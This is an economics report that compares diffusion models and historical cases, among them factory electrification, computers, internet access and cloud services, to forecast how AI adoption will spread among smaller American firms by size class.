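| Years | Critical size (employees) | Firms that have adopted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2 |
| 2 | 49 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 13 |
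| 6 | 12 | 25 |
| 8 | 6 | 41 |

In this model, firms do not learn from one another. Adoption accelerates even though the critical size for adoption falls at a constant rate, because each drop in that size brings in far more firms than the last.

A forecaster therefore cannot tell from the shape of the national curve which mechanism is at work. David shows that if firm sizes follow a log-logistic distribution, which closely resembles the lognormal, a steadily falling threshold produces an exact logistic curve. The curve's speed is λ, the rate at which the threshold falls, times a number that describes the spread of firm sizes. It does not measure how profitable the technology is. In this model, a forecaster who reuses the speed of an earlier technology is reusing the rate at which that technology became worthwhile for smaller firms.

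Adoption data by firm size can distinguish the two models. Under a strict threshold, almost every large firm adopts before any small one does. Sullivan and Wang (2017), in *Internet Banking*, found a pattern close to this among American banks that operated in a single state. In 2003, 90.5% of those with deposits above $300 million had a website where customers could make transactions, compared with 10.5% of those with deposits below $25 million. The overall rate rose from 51.8% in 2003 to 81.5% in 2007.

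AI use is much less closely related to firm size. Firms with 100 to 249 employees are roughly eleven times as large as firms with 10 to 19, but 33.5% of the larger firms use AI, compared with 22.1% of the smaller ones. The gap in log-odds is about 0.6, whereas it was 4.4 between the largest and smallest banks.

The threshold model can allow for this if firms of the same size also differ in other ways, such as industry or the owner's skills. A firm then adopts when the logarithm of its size plus a firm-specific term exceeds the logarithm of the critical size. Adoption rates of 22.1% and 33.5% are 0.34 standard deviations apart on the cumulative normal curve, while the typical sizes of the two classes, about 14 and 158 employees, are 2.42 apart in natural logarithms. Dividing 2.42 by 0.34 gives a standard deviation of about 7 for the firm-specific term, compared with 1.6 for the logarithm of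 size. The number of employees therefore explains very little about which American firms use AI, and a forecast in which AI spreads down the size classes one by one would be badly wrong.

Adoption can also make firms larger. In Sullivan and Wang's model, adopting lowers a bank's costs, so adopters grow. They estimate that internet banking and bank size each increased the other. If AI helps its users grow, some firms will be in the larger size classes partly because they adopted early, and the adoption gap between large and small firms will overstate how much size encourages adoption.

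How quickly a threshold falls depends on the technology's price and on what it replaces. Stokey describes work by Manuelli and Seshadri on American tractors, whose quality-adjusted price fell most sharply before 1920, when few farmers bought them. Farmers adopted tractors much faster after wages began to rise in the mid-1930s.

Firms may also wait for the price to fall. In a model by David and Trond Olsen, a firm buys a machine once the yearly gain from using it exceeds the interest on the purchase price plus the fall in price over the year. If a machine costs $10,000, the interest rate is 5% and the price is falling by 30% a year, waiting a year saves $500 in interest and $3,000 on the price. A firm that would gain $2,000 a year from the machine therefore does better to wait. Firms usually buy AI by monthly subscription, which largely removes this reason to delay.

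### When rivals' adoption lowers the gain

Firms can also adopt at different times because they compete. If one furniture maker cuts its costs with a new machine, it can lower its prices and gain customers. By the time a tenth furniture maker buys the machine, prices have already fallen, so it gains less. Reinganum (1981) proved in *Market structure and the diffusion of new technology* that this is enough to make even identical firms with perfect information about the technology adopt at different times.

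Massoud Karshenas and Paul Stoneman combined these ideas in 1993 in a classification that Fink and colleagues also use. Rank effects come from differences between firms, such as size, and are the basis of threshold models. Epidemic effects come from contagion. Stock effects arise when the gain from adopting shrinks as the number of users grows. Order effects arise when early adopters secure an advantage that later ones cannot, such as the best location or the most skilled staff.

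A simple equation shows what a stock effect does to a forecast. Let the yearly gain to a new adopter be g(1 − θF), where g is the gain to the first adopter and θ is the share of it that disappears by the time everyone has adopted. If adoption costs c a year, firms keep adopting until the gain equals the cost, so that

F = (1 − c/g)/θ

up to a maximum of 100%. With θ = 0.5, adoption stops at 40% if the cost is 80% of the first adopter's gain, at 80% if the cost is 60%, and reaches 100% once the cost is down to half. The ceiling moves with the cost, so a curve that has levelled off can start to rise again after a price cut.

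Stock effects alone don't predict whether large or small firms adopt first, because all the firms in Reinganum's model are identical. To explain a size gap, a model also needs a reason for large firms to gain more from adopting, but it doesn't need rivalry between firms. *Timing of New Technology Adoption* (2002), a survey of the theory, describes a model by Götz in which larger firms adopt faster even though no firm affects its rivals' profits.

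There is little evidence for stock effects, in which adoption by rivals reduces a firm's incentive to adopt. Gourlay and Pentecost (2002), in *The Determinants of Technology Diffusion*, followed British financial firms' adoption of cash machines from 1972 to 1997. Size, growth, profitability and learning helped explain when firms adopted, but there was little sign of stock effects. Some technologies instead become more valuable as use spreads. A cash machine is more valuable to a bank whose customers can find one in many places, and *Adoption of Technologies With Network Effects* reports that American banks with more branches adopted cash machines earlier. In such cases the size gap reflects the value of a network rather than cost or information.

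### Do large firms lead?

Studies usually find that large and small firms adopt new technology at different times. Mansfield (1963), in *The Speed of Response of Firms to New Techniques*, examined how a firm's size and the profitability of its investment affected how soon it took up a new technique, and also considered the firm's growth, its liquidity and its president's age. In Mansfield's studies, larger firms tended to adopt sooner. Hannan and McDowell (1984), in *The Determinants of Technology Adoption*, found that larger American banks, and banks in markets dominated by a few firms, were more likely to adopt cash machines.

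Steel is the best-known exception. After the Second World War, steelmakers gradually replaced the open-hearth furnace with the basic oxygen furnace. Oster (1982), in *The Diffusion of Innovation among Steel Firms*, studied the change plant by plant, because one company's plants could differ widely in how much they stood to gain. Plants owned by large companies tended to adopt later than similar plants owned by small ones. The pattern also appeared for continuous casting, a method of forming steel without first pouring it into separate moulds, but the difference was not statistically significant.

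Jensen (2002), in *Multiplant Firms and Innovation Diffusion*, offers an explanation for both patterns. A large firm with two plants earns more than a single-plant firm if an innovation succeeds. But it may save money by running its plants together, and it loses that saving if it has to shut one down to learn the new process. When this loss is large enough, the small firm adopts first. A retailer that tries a chatbot in one office has almost nothing to shut down, so the steel case is a weak guide to AI used through ordinary software. It is more relevant to AI that requires a firm to rebuild a production line or replace its main computer system.

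Grocery stores don't fit either pattern well. Levin, Levin and Meisel found that the very largest chains were not among the first to install optical checkout scanners. Results differ by industry and technology, so the effect of firm size in one past case may not hold in another.

### More occasions to adopt

In *The Diffusion of New Technologies* (1988; journal version 1990), Rose and Joskow showed that large firms can adopt earlier partly because they have more opportunities to adopt. They examined when American electric utilities first built a generating unit with a new type of high-pressure boiler. Utilities seldom scrapped a working unit to get the new technology, so a company could usually adopt it only when it needed more capacity.

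Their example compares a utility of 1,000 megawatts with one of 100, both growing by 10% a year and both determined to use the new boiler as soon as they can. If new units come in blocks of 100 megawatts, the large utility builds one next year and the small one may not need one for ten years. If many small utilities are at different points in that cycle, a survey five years after the boiler came on the market would find all the large utilities using it but only about half of the small ones, although every company is equally keen.

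To separate willingness to adopt from opportunity, Rose and Joskow used data on 144 utilities between 1950 and 1980, including the units that companies built with old technology after the new one was available. Building one of these units shows that a company declined the new boiler, which can't be inferred if it built nothing. For one boiler type, which 65% of the utilities had adopted by 1980, accounting for building opportunities halved the estimated effect of firm size. For a more radical design, the correction made little difference, perhaps because only 39 utilities ever adopted it.

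The correction also showed that publicly owned and cooperative utilities adopted more slowly than private ones. Because they tended to be smaller, the simpler models had attributed much of their delay to size. Similarly, if small firms are concentrated in restaurants and construction, where firms of all sizes use little AI, a model of AI adoption that leaves out industry will exaggerate the effect of being small.

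In a survey about AI, the equivalent of a building opportunity is any team or business function in which someone might use it. The BTOS counts a firm as a user if a single function uses AI. If each of n teams uses it with probability h, independently of the others, the chance that a firm answers yes is

1 − (1 − h)^n

Suppose firms consist of teams of five, and each team has a 5% chance of using AI regardless of the firm's size.

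| Employees | Teams | Firms that answer yes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 25 | 5 | 23 |
| 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 250 | 50 | 92 |

The smallest and largest firms differ by 87 percentage points on the yes-or-no question, even though their workers are equally likely to be on a team that uses AI.

The gap in the BTOS is much smaller than this. Mansfield proposed that large firms count as more progressive only if they respond faster than an equivalent number of small, independent firms would. Eleven firms with about 14 employees each have about as many employees in total as one typical firm in the class with 100 to 249. If 22.1% of firms of that smaller size use AI, the chance that at least one of the eleven does is 94%, yet only 33.5% of firms in the larger class report using AI. By Mansfield's standard, larger American firms lag smaller ones in using AI.

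The comparison probably overstates how far behind large firms' departments are. Departments in one company are not independent, since a head office can approve or ban a tool for all of them at once. The person who answers a survey for a large firm may also not know what some departments do. Even so, the calculation suggests that most of large firms' reported lead could come from having more places to use AI.

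### Matching the model to the data

The models differ greatly in how much data they need, and the simplest is often the only one that the available series can support.

| Model | Data needed | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic for each size class | Adoption rates by class at several dates, under one question, and an assumed ceiling | Only survey rates are available, and the classes rise roughly in parallel |
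| Bass | The same, from near the launch, preferably until growth has begun to slow | Many firms adopt without an example to follow, or the series starts close to zero |
| Threshold | The size distribution, the cost of adopting over time, and the gain per employee | Fixed costs are high, and adoption rises steeply with size |
| Stock and order effects | Adoption dates for competing firms in many separate markets | The question concerns one industry with few firms |
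| Occasions to adopt | The number of teams or functions in each firm, or the dates on which it could have adopted | The survey counts any use, and the forecast compares large and small firms |

A separate logistic curve for each size class, with a common speed, is a reasonable starting point for forecasting AI adoption in smaller American firms. It uses only figures that the BTOS publishes, and under suitable conditions either contagion or a falling threshold would produce such a curve. Firms with fewer than 50 employees report such similar rates that separate thresholds for them would add little. The forecaster should treat the fitted speed as a summary of recent growth, because the curve does not show what caused that growth.

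Why firms adopt at different times affects the forecast when conditions change. Suppose that 22% of firms in a size class use AI, that the log-odds are rising by 0.5 a year, and that after two years AI stops becoming cheaper or more useful. If adoption spreads by contagion towards a ceiling of 100%, it reaches about 68% after four years. If it depends on a falling threshold, it stops at about 43% because the threshold stops falling. A forecaster without evidence for either mechanism can calculate both outcomes and use the difference to help set the range of the forecast.

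## Past case: electric power in large and small factories

Electric power is a common yardstick for AI because firms in almost every industry could use it and it took decades to spread. American factories began driving machines with electric motors in about 1883. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reports that by 1929 motors made up 78% of the horsepower available for driving machinery. That figure counts horsepower rather than factories, so it does not show when small factories switched. The individual census returns that could have shown this for the whole country no longer exist, so the evidence on plant size comes mostly from North Carolina and from what engineers and power companies wrote at the time.

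### From one motor to many

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned long iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling of every floor, and leather belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room. The shafts and belts turned all day, even when few machines were working, and friction consumed between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

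Electricity changed this arrangement in three stages. At first, manufacturers replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. In 1895 the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, ran 1,200 looms from one motor in its basement. The motor let the mill use water power from a distant dam upriver but changed nothing on the factory floor.

Group drive came next, in which several smaller motors each turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, an early example, had 43 motors in perhaps 40 workshops. Managers could stop one workshop without stopping the rest, and factories typically used 20 to 25% less coal. But fuel was about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so even a 25% saving lowered total costs by less than 1%.

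The larger gains came with unit drive, which put a motor on each machine. With no shafts overhead, manufacturers could arrange machines in the order of the work, install travelling cranes and let in daylight through the roof. David and Wright (1999) point out in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that factories could be single-storey buildings with lighter walls. The U.S. Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same building. In 1901 an engineering professor who had collected manufacturers' reports on electric driving said that output often rose by 20 to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers.

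Unit drive needed new machines as well as new layouts. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their products to unit drive, and in 1926 a General Electric engineer still recommended group drive for many uses. Devine concludes that unit drive became the most common form of electric drive only after the First World War, more than 30 years after the first factory motors.

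### What the horsepower figures count

The table below shows how the capacity for driving machinery in American manufacturing changed over time. The totals and the shares for all electric motors are Devine's, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Year | Total capacity (million horsepower) | Electric motors (%) | Motors running on purchased electricity (%) | Steam, water and other non-electric drive (million horsepower) |
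|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 9.9 | under 5 | – | over 9.4 |
| 1909 | 18.6 | 25 | 9 | 13.9 |
| 1919 | 29.4 | 53 | 30 | 13.8 |
| 1929 | 43.2 | 78 | 53 | 9.5 |

Goldschlag, comparing AI with earlier technologies, cites the 78% and also a rise "from 9 percent of manufacturing horsepower in 1909 to 53 percent in 1929", which he credits to the economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz. The two figures for 1929 differ by 25 points. Judging by the column for purchased electricity, the second series probably counts only motors that ran on electricity from a utility. In 1909 factories generated the power for 64% of their motor capacity themselves, so motors running on purchased electricity made up 36% of the 25% of horsepower that was electric, or 9% of all horsepower. The same calculation gives 30% for 1919. A forecaster who took the 9% and 53% as totals would date electrification about ten years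 too late, since motors of all kinds had already reached 53% in 1919.

Both series weight factories by horsepower, so neither is an adoption rate as this report uses the term. A mill with 1,000 horsepower counts as much as 100 workshops with 10 each, so the figures mostly describe large plants. They also mix adoption with depth of use, because the motors for unit drive often had five to seven times the total capacity of the one motor that could drive the same machines as a group. For example, two identical factories might each have a 100-horsepower steam engine. If one switches to unit drive with 500 horsepower of motors, half of the factories have adopted electricity, but the electric share of horsepower is 500/600, or 83%.

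Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, counted factories in North Carolina using the reports that manufacturers made to the state's Department of Labor and Printing. Among cotton mills, 5% used electricity in 1905 and 83% in 1926, a speed of about 0.2 a year compared with 0.14 for national horsepower between 1899 and 1929. Other industries switched more slowly. Among 1,140 plants outside textiles, furniture and tobacco that appear in the reports for both 1915 and 1920, the share using electricity rose from 24% to 36%. National horsepower was already more than half electric by then. North Carolina was only slightly behind the country in its use of electricity, so most of the difference probably comes from counting every plant equally, including many small ones.

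Like the BTOS question on AI, the North Carolina count includes partial users, such as a mill with one motor beside its steam engine. About 71% of electrified mills relied on electricity alone. Compared with mills that had no electricity, these mills produced about 11% more per worker, while partly electrified mills produced hardly any more.

The North Carolina figures are therefore a closer match than the national ones for forecasting how many small firms will use AI. The AI equivalent of the horsepower share would be something like the share of all firms' work that is done with AI. Comparing the national electricity curve with an AI adoption rate that counts each firm equally makes AI look faster or slower for reasons unrelated to how quickly firms adopted either technology.

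### Why the switch took decades

The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known explanation for the delay in a 1990 article comparing the dynamo, or electric generator, with the computer, and David and Wright restate it. Most manufacturers already owned working plants built around steam or water power. Replacing them early was unprofitable, and adding motors to them brought only part of the benefit.

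Suppose, using invented figures, that a steam plant costs $2,000 a year to run and another $1,500 a year in interest and wear on the building and equipment, while an electric plant costs $2,800 a year in all. A manufacturer building a new factory compares $3,500 with $2,800 and chooses electricity. One who already owns a steam plant cannot recover the money spent on it, and therefore compares $2,000 with $2,800 and keeps using steam. That owner switches when the old plant wears out, or when the full cost of electricity falls below the running cost of steam.

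The national figures fit this account. Between 1909 and 1919 the capacity of electric motors more than tripled, but steam, water and other non-electric capacity stayed at about 14 million horsepower, so manufacturers were on balance adding motors to what they had. Non-electric capacity fell only in the 1920s, when, as David and Wright describe, a favorable investment climate encouraged new factories. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, so factories had more to gain from layouts that saved labor. Manufacturing output relative to labor and capital inputs grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929, after three decades of growth of less than 1% a year.

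Damron's data on individual mills also show that after 1915 new cotton mills overwhelmingly started with electricity, while many older ones kept steam or water. Of the 136 mills that entered after 1919, only 19 did not use electricity, and three of those had taken over an existing factory. Older textile regions changed more slowly. In 1929 purchased electricity supplied 77% of the power in North Carolina's cotton mills but 41% in those of Massachusetts, where the industry was long established.

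A rival explanation is that the price and supply of power mattered most. In *Powering Up Productivity*, Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) used the fact that early power lines could not carry electricity cheaply over long distances. They compared industries that needed a lot of power per unit of output in 1890 with industries that needed little, in large urban counties within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant and in counties farther away. If cheap electricity mattered, the power-intensive industries should have pulled ahead more in the counties near the plants.

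Where a hydroelectric plant was nearby, labor productivity grew about 4% more by 1900 in an industry at the 75th percentile of power use than in one at the 25th percentile. By 1920 the difference was about 11%. When Fiszbein and colleagues ignored location and compared only industries, the gains did not appear until 1930, roughly the long delay that earlier researchers had found. They conclude that the main barrier was expensive or unavailable power, and that factories could reorganize quickly once they had a cheap supply.

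The two explanations conflict less than they seem to. David and Wright also hold that electrification gained momentum only after 1914–17, when utility rates fell substantially in real terms. *Powering Up Productivity* tracks industries within counties, not individual factories, so new factories designed for electricity may have produced part of the quick gains. Cheap power would then explain where factories electrified, and the age of their plant would explain which ones did so first. Both can also make adoption speed up late, which a forecaster with data only to 1909 could hardly have foreseen.

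### Small plants and purchased power

Small factories had good reason to adopt electricity before large factories did, because small steam engines burned far more fuel per unit of power than large ones. In 1891 the engineer Louis Bell reported that electricity was usually cheaper than steam for small amounts of power, but that large plants still did better with steam. The historian Richard Du Boff later suggested that small factories were more likely to electrify for this reason.

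Small factories could not build their own power stations, yet between 1899 and 1909 manufacturers generated the electricity for 60 to 70% of motor capacity themselves. Many small firms instead rented space in a large building where a shared engine turned the shafts. Devine credits the utilities with making electricity available to these firms for the first time. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend motors to manufacturers and to plan and install them free of charge. In some cases, small firms were the main source of growth in demand.

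The threshold model from the previous section shows why a utility could matter so much. Suppose a generator costs $1,000 a year, motors and wiring cost $200 a year, and electricity saves $20 a year per worker. A factory that generates its own power needs 1,200/20 = 60 workers to break even. If it can buy power for the same running cost, it doesn't need a generator and breaks even with only 200/20 = 10 workers.

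Purchased power ran 57% of motor capacity by 1919, and after about 1914 utilities had more generating capacity than all other industrial establishments combined. From 1919 to 1929, the share of all horsepower that came from motors on purchased electricity rose by 23 points, while the share from motors on a factory's own electricity rose by only about two. These figures don't show that small factories caught up, because they cover factories in general, and large ones could switch from generating their own power to buying it as easily as small ones.

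In North Carolina, larger cotton mills still adopted electricity first. Damron found that among mills without electricity in one report, a mill with twice as many workers as another was about three percentage points more likely to have it by the next. Mills that ran only on steam were about eight points more likely to switch than those that ran only on water power, which cost little to use once the wheel was in place. A mill's earlier productivity made no difference to whether it switched.

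The comparison uses each mill's size before it switched to electricity, and mills did not hire significantly more workers afterwards. Growth caused by electrification therefore does not explain the result, although internet banking did make banks larger. Damron suggests that larger mills could spread the fixed cost of electrifying over more output, and concludes that the finding rules out the theory that small factories electrified first because small steam engines were uneconomical.

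That conclusion is too strong for manufacturing as a whole. Even a fairly small cotton mill needed a lot of power because it ran hundreds of similar machines for long hours. It was perhaps not the kind of plant that Bell had in mind, but a print shop with three presses was. Printing and publishing had more than a quarter of all motor capacity in American manufacturing in 1889, when motors were still small, and much of the industry quickly adopted unit drive.

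For other industries, Damron has data on the form of ownership in 1915. Corporate-owned factories were 26 percentage points more likely to use electricity than those with a single owner. The difference falls to about nine points among factories in the same industry, and to about three after also accounting for the capital invested. Among factories with the same industry and form of ownership, those with twice as much capital were only two points more likely to use electricity. Larger and better-financed factories were ahead, but much of their apparent lead came from the industries they were in.

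Location limited small firms' access to power from a utility. Factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to have electricity than those more than 70 kilometres away, but factories 30 to 70 kilometres away were not. Five of the 19 late entrants without electricity were in towns where no other mill had it. The problem was worst for farms, which are small and scattered. Only 10% of them had electricity in 1930.

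So purchased power removed one disadvantage of being small, the need for a generator, but left others: the cost of motors and wiring, access to credit, and distance from the lines. How much it narrowed the adoption gap between small and large factories is unknown, because no national adoption rates by size class survive. Fiszbein and colleagues group industries by average firm size before electrification, but they study its effects rather than who adopted first. They found that cheap electricity raised output and employment in industries where firms had been small, and raised productivity without adding jobs where firms had been large.

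### Britain, France, Germany and Japan

Other countries electrified more slowly, though how much more slowly again depends on the measure. Ristuccia and Solomou's *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?* uses electricity consumed per manufacturing worker instead of horsepower, because countries ran their motors for different numbers of hours and the usual horsepower series leaves out motors run on a factory's own electricity. For much of the period between the wars, American factories used about three times as much electricity per worker as European ones. Britain, France, Germany and Japan were roughly where the United States had been in 1907 by the early 1920s, and roughly where it had been in 1920 by the mid-1930s.

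David and Wright (2003) reached a different view of Britain in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*. They thought the diffusion of electric power in British manufacturing had essentially matched the American level by the end of the 1930s. Ristuccia and Solomou suggest that both views may be right, since most British factories could have adopted electricity while each used much less of it than American factories did.

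Price is the most likely reason the other four countries lagged the United States. In 1935 British manufacturers paid about 1.65 US cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly 50% more than American ones. American labor was also at least twice as expensive relative to electricity as labor in the other four countries, so replacing labor with motors saved more there. These figures are national totals with no breakdown by plant size, so they cannot show whether small British or German workshops were further behind than large ones. But a forecast that applied the American curve for electricity per worker to any of the four countries, starting from the same year, would have been about 15 years too early.

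## Past cases: computers and the internet in small businesses

No national figures on electricity use by size of factory survive, but official surveys break down computer and internet use by size of business. Most of these surveys cover a single point in time, so any figure for how many years small firms trailed large ones is an estimate. The lag depends mainly on what counts as use. Small businesses got a computer or an internet connection within about three years of larger ones. For technologies that change how a business works, such as computer-aided design and paid cloud services, the lag was roughly eight to fifteen years.

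### Computers in offices and shops

The longest American series on computer use covers workers rather than firms. The Census Bureau asked about computers in a household survey in October 1984, 1989, 1993 and 1997 (Newburger, *Computer Use in the United States*, 1999). The share of employed adults who used a computer at work was 24.6% in 1984 (Goldschlag), 37% in 1989 (Tech Monitor), 49.8% in 1997 (Goldschlag) and 53.5% in September 2001 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Computer and Internet Use at Work in 2001*, 2002).

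With a ceiling of 100%, the speed of this series was 0.12 a year from 1984 to 1989, 0.07 from 1989 to 1997 and 0.04 after that. A steady fall in speed suggests that the assumed ceiling is too high. With a ceiling of 60%, the three speeds are 0.17, 0.14 and 0.13, which are much closer to constant. That ceiling is plausible, since roofers and waiters had little use for a computer at work in 2001.

*Main Street in the Digital Age* (Buckley and Montes, 2002), a US Commerce Department report, breaks down computer use by size of employer. In late 1999, 30.6% of people at employers with fewer than 25 staff regularly used a personal computer at work, compared with 35.7% at employers with 25 to 99 and 45.1% at larger ones. The overall figure was 40.6%, nine points below the Census Bureau's figure for two years earlier, but computer use had not fallen. The 1999 survey asked only about regular use of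 personal computers, so it left out occasional users and people who worked at a mainframe terminal.

Occupation and industry mattered more than employer size for PC use at work. At employers with fewer than 25 staff, 56.2% of managers and professionals used a PC, compared with 18.6% of service workers at employers with 100 or more. In health care, PC use was almost as common at the smallest employers (43.1%) as at the largest (45.0%), because many of the smallest were doctors' and dentists' offices.

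Firms acquired computers well before most of their staff used one. Bitler, Robb and Wolken's *Financial Services Used by Small Businesses* reports on a Federal Reserve survey of 3,561 firms with fewer than 500 employees. In 1998, 76.3% of these firms used computers, including 70.8% of those with up to four employees and 88.5% of those with five or more. About 74% of all the firms used them for bookkeeping or inventory, 59% to reach the internet and 15% for banking. The survey counted a firm with one PC for its accounts as a user, even if only one person used it. The 1987 and 1993 rounds did not ask about computers, so the survey gives only one point on the diffusion curve and cannot show how fast computer use spread.

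*Small Business and Computers* (Bitler, 2001) used the same survey to examine which small firms had adopted computers. Larger and younger firms were more likely to have them, as were firms with better-educated owners and those selling to national or international markets. Firms with computers did not have higher profits or sales once Bitler accounted for firm, manager and owner characteristics. A simpler analysis, using only the variables that most business surveys collect, made computers look very profitable. A forecaster who compares users with non-users can overestimate a technology's payoff in the same way.

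The gap between small and large firms was wider in spending than in ownership. In 1998, firms with fewer than 25 employees invested $367 per employee in computers and related equipment, compared with $1,147 at firms with 500 or more. Industry again made a large difference, with small finance, insurance and property firms spending $1,384 per employee and large construction firms $493. The summary of *Main Street in the Digital Age* puts large firms' spending on computers and communications at $8,700 per employee, but the report's own table shows that this figure covers equipment of every kind.

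### Computer-based technology in factories

Manufacturing has better records of technologies that change the work itself. In 1988 the Census Bureau surveyed about 10,000 plants with 20 or more employees on whether they used any of 17 advanced technologies. The plants made metal products, machinery, electronics, transport equipment or instruments. *Technology Usage in U.S. Manufacturing Industries* (Dunne, 1991) reports the results by number of employees.

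| Technology in 1988 | 20–99 employees (%) | 100–499 employees (%) | 500 or more employees (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-aided design or engineering | 34.1 | 57.1 | 86.1 |
| Numerically controlled machines | 33.9 | 53.1 | 74.4 |
| Computers on the factory floor | 20.9 | 43.8 | 70.2 |
| Factory computer network | 13.0 | 24.9 | 52.1 |
| Pick-and-place robots | 3.2 | 14.6 | 44.1 |

Dunne found that plant size mattered for the adoption of all 17 technologies, even among plants in the same industry and of similar age. Plant age mattered much less, perhaps because a plant could add a design workstation without replacing its building. In electrification, by contrast, new cotton mills had been well ahead of old ones.

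The Census Bureau repeated the survey in 1993, so we can estimate how fast adoption grew. Weighting Dunne's industry figures by the number of plants in each industry gives 39% using computer-aided design (CAD) in 1988. Gale's *Rural Manufacturing on the Crest of the Wave* reports nearly 60% in 1993, which implies a logistic growth rate of about 0.17 a year. Gale also found that the smallest plants used an average of 2.4 of the 17 technologies, medium-sized plants 4.8 and the largest about 8. Rural and urban plants of the same size hardly differed.

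CAD was unusual in growing this fast. McGuckin, Streitwieser and Doms (1996), in *The Effect of Technology Use on Productivity Growth*, compared the two surveys and found that the use of some technologies stagnated or fell. The share of plants with at least one of the 17 technologies rose only from 68.4% to about 75%. The average plant added or dropped about four technologies, for a net gain of less than one since 1988. An adoption rate is the net result of firms starting and stopping, so it can stay flat even when firms experiment a lot.

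Plant closures also affect the adoption rate. According to a literature review reposted by the blog blogger2people (2012), Doms, Dunne and Roberts found that plants using more of these technologies grew faster and closed less often than otherwise similar plants. If small plants without the technology are more likely to close, the adoption rate among small plants rises even when no surviving plant adopts it. Growth would also move some adopters into a larger size class, as it did among the banks that offered internet banking. However, in a preliminary check, Dunne found that a plant's employment growth had little relation to its use of technology, though its capital growth was related.

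Such technologies can take decades to spread. IndustryWeek's *2007 IW/MPI Census* found that just over half of American manufacturing plants used CAD or computer-aided engineering, with larger plants still ahead. The 1993 figure was higher, at 60%, because that survey left out the smallest plants, as well as industries such as food and clothing. Robots have spread even more slowly. Goldschlag reports that 12% of manufacturing establishments used them in 2021, sixty years after a factory installed the first one.

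### Internet access and business over the internet

Basic internet access reached businesses much faster. The Census Bureau asked manufacturing plants about it in 2000, and *Main Street in the Digital Age* reports the answers of nearly 39,000 plants by size. The last column, calculated from those answers, shows the gap in log-odds between each size class and the largest plants.

| Employees in the plant | Plants with internet access in 2000 (%) | Log-odds behind the largest plants |
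|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 47.1 | 3.04 |
| 5–9 | 52.1 | 2.84 |
| 10–19 | 64.7 | 2.32 |
| 20–49 | 76.2 | 1.76 |
| 50–99 | 84.9 | 1.20 |
| 100–249 | 91.5 | 0.55 |
| 250–499 | 94.1 | 0.15 |
| 500 or more | 94.9 | 0 |

The overall rate among these plants was 83.9%, but the sample contained mostly larger plants, so this is a poor guide to the typical plant. The table also counts plants, whereas the Federal Reserve's 1998 survey counted firms in all industries. That survey found that 53.8% of firms with up to four employees used computers to reach the internet, more than the 47.1% of the smallest plants two years later. Because the surveys cover different populations, only comparisons between size classes within one survey are reliable.

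By 2000 almost all large plants were online, so further growth had to come mostly from smaller ones. The gap in internet access between large and small plants would shrink as long as small plants kept connecting.

Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2002), in *Digital Dispersion*, studied 86,879 American business establishments with 100 or more employees at the end of 2000. They separated participation, meaning basic internet access for uses such as e-mail and browsing, from enhancement, meaning use of the internet to change how a business operates. To count as enhancement, an establishment had to commit to at least two internet projects of a more demanding kind, such as customer service, purchasing or enterprise resource planning (ERP), the software that links a company's accounts, stock, orders and staff records.

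The participation rate was 88.6%, and it was above 90% in most industries. The enhancement rate was 12.6%, or 23.2% when Forman and colleagues included establishments that had only begun to experiment with such projects. They knew of no earlier major technology, including electricity and the telephone, that had spread so fast to such varied industries, but they were referring to participation. A curve for "internet use" in 2000 could have placed these businesses near the end of the S or near its start, depending on which measure it used.

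The study leaves out establishments with fewer than 100 employees, so it doesn't measure the size gap directly. Forman and colleagues cite earlier work showing that very small establishments rarely invested in enhancement. *Main Street in the Digital Age* reports a survey by the business information company Dun & Bradstreet in which about 67% of firms with up to 25 employees had internet access in 2001. Of those, 44% bought things online and 27% sold online, or 29% and 18% of all firms of that size.

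In the 1960s, long before the web, some manufacturers began using electronic data interchange (EDI), in which companies' computers exchange orders and invoices directly. By 1999 electronic sales of all kinds, including EDI, were 12% of manufacturers' shipments but only 0.5% of retail sales. Some thirty years after the first firms started, small plants still sold a smaller share of their output electronically than large ones. A supplier needs compatible systems and enough orders from the same customer to make EDI worthwhile, and a large plant is more likely to have both.

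Forman and colleagues also found that industries ranked roughly the same in internet use as they had in computer use. Finance, utilities, electronics and printing were leading users of computers around 1980 and were still among the medium to high users of the internet in 2000. Most of the laggards were also the same. The main exceptions were wholesale trade and water transport, which moved up because the internet helped them coordinate deliveries. Earlier technologies can therefore help a forecaster identify which industries will be slow to adopt AI, even if AI spreads at a different speed.

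### Cloud services and enterprise software

Cloud services let a firm rent software, storage and computing power over the internet, which should suit small firms because they don't have to buy servers. Eurostat publishes the share of firms that pay for cloud services. The Brussels Times' *EU cloud computing use surges, adoption triples in a decade* gives 17.8% in 2014, and Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus enterprises keep pace with EU shift to cloud services* (2026) gives 45.3% in 2023 and 52.7% in 2025. Assuming a ceiling of 100%, the logistic growth rate was 0.15 a year both before and after 2023, so the three points lie almost exactly on one logistic curve.

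Talanews (2026), a blog, reproduces Eurostat's figures by firm size. The 2023 rates for small and large firms and all the speeds are calculated from those figures.

| Employees in the firm | 2023 (%) | 2025 (%) | Speed (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–49 | 41.8 | 49.3 | 0.15 |
| 50–249 | 59.1 | 66.8 | 0.17 |
| 250 or more | 77.8 | 84.7 | 0.23 |

The gap between small and large firms narrowed slightly in percentage points, from 36.0 to 35.4, but widened in log-odds, from 1.58 to 1.74. On the logistic model, large firms moved further ahead, and the percentage-point gap shrank only because few large firms were left to adopt.

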